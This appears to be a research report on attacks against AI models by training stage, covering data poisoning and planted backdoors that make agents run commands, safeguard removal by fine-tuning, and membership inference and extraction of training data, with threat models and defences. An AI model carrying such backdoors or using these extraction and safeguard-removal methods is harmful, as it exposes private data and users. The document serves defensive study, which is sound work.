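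None of these experiments shows that an attacker can poison the pre-training of a speech or music generator, but there are reasons to expect that it's possible. These generators train in much the same way as the text and image models that researchers have already poisoned. Microsoft also used a speech-recognition program to write most of the transcripts for VALL-E's training data, so a recording that fooled the program would have entered the data with a false transcript. This audio version of the attack on image captioners remains hypothetical.

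AntiFake, a tool that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023, protects speakers by altering a recording so that cloning software produces a voice that sounds like someone else. Hönig and colleagues mention similar work on audio datasets and expect it to have the same weakness as the tools that protect pictures, because the speaker also has to publish first.

Unlike copying an artist's style, voice cloning can be done without fine-tuning, using models such as VALL-E. A protected clip then interferes with a trained model without changing its weights, so it acts as data poisoning only if someone trains a model on it.

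### The evidence by kind of model and stage

In the table below, "shown at scale" means that researchers carried out the attack on a model or dataset about as large as those in real use. It doesn't mean that anyone has harmed users this way. The text row summarises the earlier sections, for comparison.

| Kind of model | Poisoning during pre-training | Poisoning during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
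| Text | Shown at scale for simple backdoors, in models with up to 13 billion parameters | Shown at scale, including on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Image | Shown in small experiments, on up to 1 million pairs | Shown at scale, on Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX |
| Multimodal | Shown at scale for image encoders, on 400 million pairs | Shown in small experiments |
| Audio, producing text or labels | Not shown for large-scale pre-training | Shown in small experiments |
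| Audio, producing speech or music | Unclear, as the experiments above don't cover it | Unclear for backdoors; protective tools exist |

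## Recovering training data from a finished model

Some attackers try to recover a model's training data, such as a phone number from a web page, a novel or a company's customer records, rather than change the model's behaviour. They usually act after all training has ended, but they target a particular stage in the sense that they exploit the information it left in the weights.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

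*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition of memorisation, in which a model has memorised an item if somebody can tell from the model whether it was trained on that item. Training data extraction means getting the model to reproduce the item. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success only if the model continues with exactly the other 50.

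Membership inference means deciding whether an item was in the training data. The attacker must already have the item, but can still learn something private from the result. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, an attacker who finds that somebody's record was among them learns that the person was a patient.

The difficulty with extraction is telling real training text from text the model made up. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, but that models may attribute such information to the wrong person. Attackers therefore often generate a lot of text and then use a membership test to pick out the parts that are probably genuine.

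### The loss threshold

Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses. The simplest membership test computes a text's loss and calls the text a member of the training data if the loss is below a threshold. Here are six invented texts:

| Text | In the training data? | Loss | Loss under a reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| B | Yes | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
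| C | Yes | 2.9 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| D | No | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| E | No | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| F | No | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 2.0, the test correctly flags two of the three members, A and B, but misses C and wrongly flags D. Text D might be a standard software licence, which any model predicts well. Text C is so unusual that its loss stays high even after training.

A reference model that was not trained on the data in question helps correct for this. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is the same model before fine-tuning. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 on the difference separates members from non-members perfectly.

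With real data, fine-tuning can lower a model's loss on unseen texts almost as much as on the training texts. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on other texts from the same source. Most of the improvement came from learning the subject, which lowers the loss on both sets of texts.

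If few of the records are members, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false positives than true ones, as with scans for backdoors. So researchers often report the share of members a test finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. They also report the AUC, the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the plain losses in the table give 5/9, or about 0.56.

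### Pre-training data

A model is trained on most of its pre-training data only once or a few times, among trillions of tokens, so a single text usually leaves little trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of five tests on the Pythia models. On a sample of the whole corpus, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.513 for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, and the best of the five tests reached 0.558. Computer code was the only kind of data where any test exceeded 0.6.

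Part of the problem is that non-members share text with members. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, 32.5% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data. Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared texts from before the model's cut-off date with newer ones. Duan and colleagues suggest that those tests detected the difference in date rather than membership.

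These weak results could mean that the tests were poor or that there was little to find. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pre-trained over 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Each attack uses 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of them were therefore trained on any given text, so the attacker can check whether the target model's loss on that text is closer to the losses of the models trained on it or to those of the rest.

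Even this attack had an AUC of at most 0.699 on models that trained once on the usual amount of text for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter. On the largest of these models, with about 1 billion parameters, the AUC was only 0.553. Training on less data could raise the risk. The attack reached an AUC of 0.753 on one smaller model that trained once on about a million texts. It would be too expensive for an outsider to run against a commercial model, so its results are best read as a rough upper limit on what cheaper tests could achieve in similar conditions.

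Training on the same data more than once raised the risk. A small model trained once on a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while the same kind of model trained twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens, gave 0.744. In another model, ten passes over the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

Being easy to identify as training data did not make a text easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were members of the training set. Extracting the easiest member would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

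Famous books are a different matter, because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that extraction consistently increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial chatbots. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

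| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Did they have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The novel is an extreme case. The team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, yet most of its experiments on 11 books in copyright recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of the companies' safeguards.

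### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small, often private, and usually seen several times during training, which makes membership easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces a test that uses only the tokens the model gets wrong. A gradient step has the most effect where the model gave the correct token a low probability, so these tokens show most clearly whether a text was in the training data.

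The test compares the fine-tuned model with the original at those tokens. It adds up all the rises in log-probability and divides them by all the falls. Rises of 0.6 and 0.3 with falls of 0.1 and 0.2 would give a score of 3, which suggests a member. The table shows the share of members found among news articles, at a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Model | Fine-tuning all the weights | Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter |
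|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Adapters leak much less, but the reduction depends on the data. On a different news dataset, the test found 46.7% of members in Llama 2 with an adapter of the same size. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter configuration, so a company shouldn't treat LoRA as a privacy guarantee.

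Chen, Du and colleagues compare losses within short windows of text and give each window one vote, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the result. Their test had an average AUC of 0.839 over 11 datasets, against 0.754 for the best earlier test. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, far below the best figures in the table. Those figures come from different models, data and training, so no single number describes how much fine-tuning leaks.

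Both tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which a provider can withhold. But according to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), existing tests that use only the generated text work very well on fine-tuning data, though they barely work on pre-training data.

Fine-tuning data can also be valuable without being private, since a good dataset is expensive to make. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the marker that opens a user's turn, which normally enters training only during fine-tuning. Given just the opening markers, OLMo 2 wrote questions and answers that often closely resembled its SFT data. Counting only near-exact matches would have missed at least nine-tenths of these close resemblances, because the model changed details such as the wrong options in a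 multiple-choice question. The backdoor scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues also relies on models' tendency to reproduce fine-tuning data when given these markers.

The team then trained a new model on about 930,000 of these extracted examples. It scored about as well on most tests as a model trained on the original data, but scored 50% on following precise instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. A close paraphrase is as good as the original for copying a dataset, but not for recovering personal data, since a phone number with one wrong digit is not that person's number. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that ten times as many secrets leak.

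A second model repeated questions from its reinforcement learning data word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and doesn't directly teach it to predict the questions. The method requires control over the markers, and companies with closed models don't normally give users that control.

### Fine-tuning that brings back pre-training data

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can recover pre-training data that prompting alone would not reveal. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as evidence that fine-tuning interfaces increase leakage. The attacker starts with a few real pairs of names and email addresses from the pre-training data, fine-tunes the model to give the address for a name, and then asks for other people's addresses.

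Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of names and email addresses was enough to recover nearly 70% of the tested addresses, for less than $20. The proposed explanation is that later training had mostly disrupted the network's last layer. In GPT-2, the earlier layers still linked names with addresses, and a little fine-tuning on similar pairs restored the link in the last layer.

Some of the 70% may be correct guesses rather than memorized addresses, because many of the addresses came from Enron emails, and company addresses often follow a pattern based on employees' names. Social security numbers have no such pattern, and in a separate test on GPT-2 models the attack recovered only 2.08% of them.

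Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, training only on novels by Haruki Murakami. Given only summaries, the models then reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

The researchers measured the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in runs of at least five matching words, counting a word if it matched in any of 100 attempts per passage. GPT-4o averaged 7.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 48.5% on other authors' books, with the highest results between 85% and 90%. This measure is generous, since over three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten. But coincidence can't explain the longest runs, which exceeded 460 words, or GPT-4o's reproduction of 69% of the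 children's novel *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels was about as effective at getting models to reproduce books as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost no effect, probably because those stories, unlike Woolf's novels, were not in the pre-training data. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced books readily and the chatbot version hardly did, but fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami restored most of the ability. As with refusals, the developer's fine-tuning had suppressed the behaviour without erasing the memorised text that made it possible.

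A fine-tuning service would struggle to screen for this because expanding plot summaries is an ordinary task for a writing assistant. The service can still filter the finished model's output, and such filtering lowered some of Gemini's scores.

### Pictures and sound

Image generators also memorise some of their training data. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and others generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, using the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training pictures, and found 109 near-copies. They recovered about 0.03% of the pictures they targeted, which they had chosen as the most likely to be memorised.

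Fine-tuning makes recovery of training data much more likely. An adapter trained on five photographs of a person is meant to reproduce that person's face, so anyone who gets the file can use it to do so. Speech models adapted to one speaker raise the same problem with voices. Wang and Luan treat membership inference and extraction as one class of attack across language, vision and audio, but there is much less evidence on how leakage from audio and multimodal models differs between pre-training and fine-tuning.

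### Removing duplicates

Because repeated text leaks more, developers can reduce leakage by removing duplicates before training. Duan and colleagues found that membership tests worked less well on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. Deduplicating pre-training data requires comparing billions of documents, but it saves the computation of training on the same text again.

Developers sometimes undo part of the benefit of deduplication by repeating documents on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best web documents. Removing copies of a page also doesn't remove a passage that thousands of different pages quote.

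Removing duplicates from a fine-tuning dataset takes little compute because the dataset is small, but it achieves less if the developer then trains on the whole dataset three times. Fewer passes would help, though even one can be enough to leak information about the training data. In a test on GPT-2 XL, Ilić and colleagues correctly identified 54.1% of the training examples as members of the training set after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

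### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the finished model. Take two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set *S* of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. To provide this guarantee, the trainer computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum before each model update.

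The guarantee limits every membership test, because a positive test result is one such set of results. The share of members a test finds can be at most *e*^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a false alarm rate of 1%, that is about 7.4%. With ε = 8, *e*^ε is nearly 3,000, so the limit is practically 100%. Models trained with ε = 8 may still resist real attacks well, but the guarantee no longer ensures it.

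Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, applied differential privacy to the whole pre-training of a Google model with 1 billion parameters, with ε of at most 2. They tested about a million pieces of training text and detected no memorisation, whereas every comparable Gemma model without this protection showed some. However, the model performed much worse than an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, scoring 11.2% on a test of general knowledge compared with 39.8%. Its overall performance was similar to that of a model from 2019.

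The differential privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, and repeated sequences count as different examples. For a text that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which is almost no protection. It therefore works best on data without duplicates.

Applying it only during fine-tuning is much cheaper, but leaves the pre-training data as exposed as before. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured what it does to accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pre-training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. The table shows the share of its claims that were correct:

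| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning GPT-J with differential privacy at ε = 8 taught it no measurable facts about AI topics, most of which it could not have seen in pre-training. This is partly intended, since differential privacy hides facts that appear in only one example. But the model wrote false claims in its articles instead of leaving those facts out. The fine-tuning did not noticeably affect what the model already knew from pre-training.

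Ramesh and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy when developers apply differential privacy in pre-training. They compare VaultGemma with other Gemma models, but the models also differ in their training recipes, and VaultGemma's ε was much stricter than 8 or 16. The training stage probably matters, but this comparison can't show how much.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing the protection as well as calculating it. A developer can add invented, easily recognised examples called canaries, such as a fake account number, to the training data and then measure how well an attack detects them. This is practical for a company that fine-tunes on private records, because it can afford to train again with different settings if the canaries leak.

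## Building a threat model from the two stages

A threat model for one organisation can start from the attack classes in the earlier sections, which this table brings together:

| Attack class | Stage where the attacker acts | Access needed | Likely attacker | Party harmed | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | Before a developer collects data for pre-training or mid-training | A web page, a comment form or an expired domain | Propagandists, criminals, protesters | Users of every product built on the model | Checking and filtering sources; limits on the finished system |
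| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Before or during fine-tuning | A job writing examples, a popular dataset or a teacher model | Contractors, dataset publishers | The developer and its users | Vetting suppliers; testing the model with and without each one's data |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | A new round of fine-tuning | The weights, or an account with a fine-tuning service | People who want help that the model refuses | Outsiders, such as fraud victims | For a service, screening data and testing the result; for open weights, keeping dangerous knowledge out of pre-training |
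| Poisoned models and adapters | Before the victim downloads the file | An account on a model-sharing site | Criminals, dishonest suppliers | Developers who use the file, and their users | Checking the file against the original developer's hash; limits on the finished system |
| Recovery of training data | Usually after all training | Queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | Competitors, or anyone looking for private details | People and authors whose data the model learned from | Removing duplicates, differential privacy, restricting who can query |

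The "likely attacker" column is mostly judgement, because few public cases identify one.

Employees and intruders don't fit into a single row, since anyone who can write to a developer's files may be able to tamper with every stage. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2023 exercise that found over 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and they held more than 1,000 different AI models. Ordinary passwords and permissions would have prevented this.

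Five questions help to adapt the table to a particular organisation. Here are the answers for three invented ones:

| Question | Laboratory pre-training on web crawls | Hospital fine-tuning a downloaded model | Company selling fine-tuning as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data is it? | Strangers' web pages, then bought and synthetic examples | Its patients' records, on top of a corpus it has never seen | Each customer's, on top of a corpus it has never seen |
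| Whose weights does training start from? | Nobody's, as they are random | Another developer's, from a sharing site | A laboratory's, under licence |
| Who can change the data or weights? | Anyone who publishes on the web, and contractors | The original developer, anyone who re-uploaded the model, and staff who write records | Every customer |
| What later training follows? | Several phases of fine-tuning | None | Sometimes another round by the same customer |
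| What may the model do when deployed? | Browse the web and run commands | Read records and draft letters | Whatever the customer builds, but only on the company's servers |

Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend an acceptable level, because that depends on the use. Applying their definition to the three organisations gives this ranking, with 1 as the most serious threat:

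| Attack class | Laboratory | Hospital | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Poisoned models and adapters | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Recovery of training data | 3 | 1 | 2 |

### The laboratory

The laboratory's threat model puts poisoned web pages first because the laboratory can't choose who writes them and its model can run commands. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, it took about half a million documents to make the planted command work reliably. With 2,500 documents, the command still appeared at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, although this result comes from a single training run.

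Poisoning fine-tuning data takes far fewer examples than poisoning pre-training data, but it ranks second because the laboratory knows its suppliers and can check their work. A laboratory that bought all its preference data from one unfamiliar contractor could reasonably rank this threat first.

The evidence from real products is stronger for training data recovery than for either kind of poisoning, since researchers have extracted most of a novel from commercial chatbots. Data recovery still ranks third because a leaked novel usually does less damage than an agent that runs a stranger's program.

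Safeguard removal ranks fourth because the weights are private and an attacker would have to steal them. If the laboratory published the weights, this threat would rank first, because people have already made thousands of open-weight variants that lack safeguards.

Poisoned model downloads rank last because the laboratory starts training from random weights. It may still use other developers' models to filter web pages or write training examples, so it should check those too.

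### The hospital

The most serious threat to the hospital is that somebody recovers patient records. Membership tests expose small, private fine-tuning datasets most easily. Differential privacy would help, but it can cause the model to make false claims, which is a serious drawback in medicine.

The risk depends largely on who can query the model. If only clinicians who are already allowed to read the records can use it, an attacker has little to gain. The risk rises if the hospital gives the model to a research partner or publishes its adapter, because the recipient can then run any test they like.

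The second threat is a poisoned download. No scanner can rule out a backdoor, but malicious code is more likely, and checking the file's hash and opening it on an isolated machine would deal with that.

Poisoned pre-training data is third, and the hospital can't inspect it. Vectra AI describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters produced 7.2% more harmful completions than clean ones but did equally well on standard benchmarks. Fine-tuning on patient records might not correct such errors, because a treatment record seldom explains whether a vaccine is safe.

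Tampering with the records ranks fourth. Staff could do it, and so could patients if the training data includes their online portal messages, but few would have a reason to. Safeguard removal ranks last because staff who want a chatbot without refusals can download one. The hospital should still repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning, because even harmless data can weaken refusals by accident.

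### The fine-tuning service

Safeguard removal ranks first among the threats to the fine-tuning service. An attacker needs only an account, a few examples and very little money, though the company can screen the data, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

Recovery of training data ranks second because a customer can use fine-tuning to make the model reproduce books or email addresses from the pre-training corpus. If the company trains a shared model on several customers' uploads, one customer could also extract another's secrets. Giving each customer a separate adapter avoids this.

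The third case is a customer who unknowingly uploads a poisoned public dataset. The company may not be able to recognise the poison, because honest customers also train models to respond in special ways to particular words. For example, a retailer might want a fixed answer whenever a message contains a product code.

Poisoned pre-training data ranks fourth. It could affect every customer, but planting it takes more work than opening an account. A poisoned download ranks last because the company gets the model directly from the laboratory.

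An attacker can also use an upload to attack the company's computers without changing any model. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, according to Vectra AI. A fine-tuning service should therefore process uploads in an isolated environment, even if it has no reason to suspect the customer.

### Which rankings rest on evidence

Vectra AI searched several industry surveys and Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a figure on how often data poisoning happens, and found none. The likelihoods behind all three rankings are therefore judgements.

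The evidence is strongest for the threat ranked first for the service, because the attack is cheap and almost anyone can get the necessary access. Good evidence also supports moving safeguard removal to the top when a laboratory publishes its weights. For the hospital, experiments support the claim that fine-tuned models leak, but only the hospital can judge whether anyone with access would exploit this.

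The order of the laboratory's two poisoning threats is much less certain, as is the order of the hospital's second and third threats. Nobody has measured how often outsiders succeed in poisoning a commercial corpus, or how many shared models have backdoors in their weights.

OWASP (2026), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, faced the same difficulty with its latest Top 10 for applications built on language models. It based the ranking three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on a record of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the record contained 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

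OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. That may be right, but one could say the same of any feared attack that rarely appears in the record. A threat model should therefore give the reason for each ranking and the evidence that would change it.

### Controls that work when nobody finds the poison

Because a developer can't guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling what the finished agent does. The planted command has to run before it can do harm, whatever the trigger was and whichever stage the poison entered. Three controls can stop it:

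- Least privilege means giving the model only the access its task requires. The hospital's model could read the record of one patient at a time and have no permission to change it.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If the laboratory's agent can connect only to approved addresses, it can't download a program from an attacker's server.
- Approval means that a person confirms a risky action before it happens. The hospital's model could draft a letter, for instance, but a doctor would have to send it.

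These controls address what OWASP calls excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third place in its 2026 list. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* attributes the risk to tools that can do more than the task requires, overly broad permissions, and irreversible actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises giving agents fewer tools and limiting each tool's functions and permissions.

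A simple calculation shows how the controls combine. When a triggered prompt arrives, the chance of harm is

$$p_{\text{harm}} = p_{\text{backdoor works}} \times p_{\text{sandbox fails}} \times p_{\text{reviewer approves}}$$

In the largest model in the agent experiment, the ordinary trigger worked on 50.9% of single tries. If the sandbox let through 5% of malicious commands and a reviewer approved 20% of those, the chance of harm would fall to 0.509 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. The 5% and 20% rates are invented, and an attacker could raise them by choosing a command that needs only approved addresses and looks routine to the reviewer.

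Reviewers may also stop reading if they have to approve hundreds of actions a day. It is probably better to ask them only about actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company, and rely on the sandbox for the rest.

Advice written for prompt injection doesn't always apply to backdoors. HackerDNA describes one check in the 2026 list, the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. An agent is in danger if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities is meant to prevent the worst attacks.

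If the model has a backdoor, blocking untrusted content may not be enough, because the attacker's instructions are already in the weights and an ordinary file path in an employee's request can trigger them. The developer would have to restrict the agent's access to private data or its outside connections, and also its ability to delete things.

None of these controls helps much when the answer itself is harmful. A backdoored coding assistant could add a subtle security flaw to a program without running any suspicious command, and the flaw would leave the sandbox with the finished code. Developers need to check such output separately, for example with code review and security tests.

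The *Nature Medicine* study tested a check of this kind, which compared the models' medical statements with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but the reported accuracy implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A hospital might accept that rate if a doctor reads every draft anyway.

Whoever runs the system can also switch these controls off, so the controls can't stop someone who has removed the safeguards from their own copy of an open-weight model.

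### How four frameworks divide the threats

Organisations often have to describe their threats in the terms of a published framework. Four widely cited ones are the OWASP list, MITRE ATLAS, the 2025 data security guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. MITRE is a US nonprofit, and ATLAS is its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The table shows roughly where each attack class belongs:

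| Attack class | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | CISA and partners | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Maliciously modified data | Data poisoning |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Data and Model Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Maliciously modified data | Data poisoning |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | Probably Data and Model Poisoning | Poison AI Model | Outside its main subject | Not named |
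| Poisoned models and adapters | Supply Chain | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Data supply chain, in part | Model poisoning |
| Recovery of training data | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Data protection measures | Confidentiality attacks |

The first two rows are identical, so none of the four frameworks has separate headings for poisoned pre-training data and poisoned fine-tuning data. A company that copied its headings from one of them could easily treat a web crawl and a contractor's answers as a single risk with one set of controls.

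The previous version of OWASP's entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, named pre-training and fine-tuning as possible targets but gave a single list of ten controls for both. One control was to vet data vendors, which suits purchased training examples but not web pages written by strangers. The 2026 edition, published in August, covers more points of entry, including the documents a system searches while answering. Invicti reports that it also absorbs "fine-tuning subversion", which probably includes removing a model's safeguards.

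OWASP's separate guide, the AI Exchange, comes closer to the method used here. It gives one threat model for generative models that an organisation trains or fine-tunes, and another for models it uses as they are. This would distinguish the hospital from a clinic that only uses a ready-made chatbot, but not from the laboratory.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) sorts attacks into 16 tactics by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Some of its descriptions also identify the training stage involved. For example, one covers outside labelling services, and another covers downloaded models that a victim fine-tunes on private data.

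Other entries combine attacks that need different defences. For example, the *Poison AI Model* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, gives the ATLAS definition of a poisoned model, which includes direct changes to the weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. The attacker could be a stranger with a website, a dishonest supplier or a paying customer.

ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence for it. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it. Training data poisoning is labelled "Realized", but ATLAS also covers systems such as spam filters, so the label doesn't show that anyone has successfully poisoned the pre-training of a generative model.

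Anyone who cites ATLAS should record the version, because MITRE releases updates about once a month. In July 2026, MITRE merged three techniques for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools into one, so older guides may use identifiers that no longer exist.

CISA and other agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published their voluntary guidance on 22 May 2025. It divides the risks into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is a gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate without any attacker. The guidance also follows data throughout an AI system's life, but its phases, such as data collection and deployment, don't separate pre-training from fine-tuning.

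The guidance is more specific about web data than the other three, naming both attacks Carlini and colleagues described: buying expired domains and editing a page just before a snapshot. ExecutiveGov lists quality controls and checks on where data came from among the recommendations. A hospital that downloads a model can't run those checks on the original corpus, so the guidance suggests that it ask the model's developer for assurances about the training data.

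Article 15 is the only one of the four that is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against manipulation of the training data, which it calls data poisoning, and of "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. That wording fits the hospital well because it separates the hospital's own data from the downloaded model. For the laboratory, "training data" covers both the web crawl and the fine-tuning examples.

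The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model for triage would probably have to comply, but a hospital that used its model only to draft routine letters might not.

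The laboratory's base model is not a high-risk system by itself. If it is among the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires its developer to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. That duty has applied since August 2025. The article doesn't mention poisoning or distinguish between stages of training.
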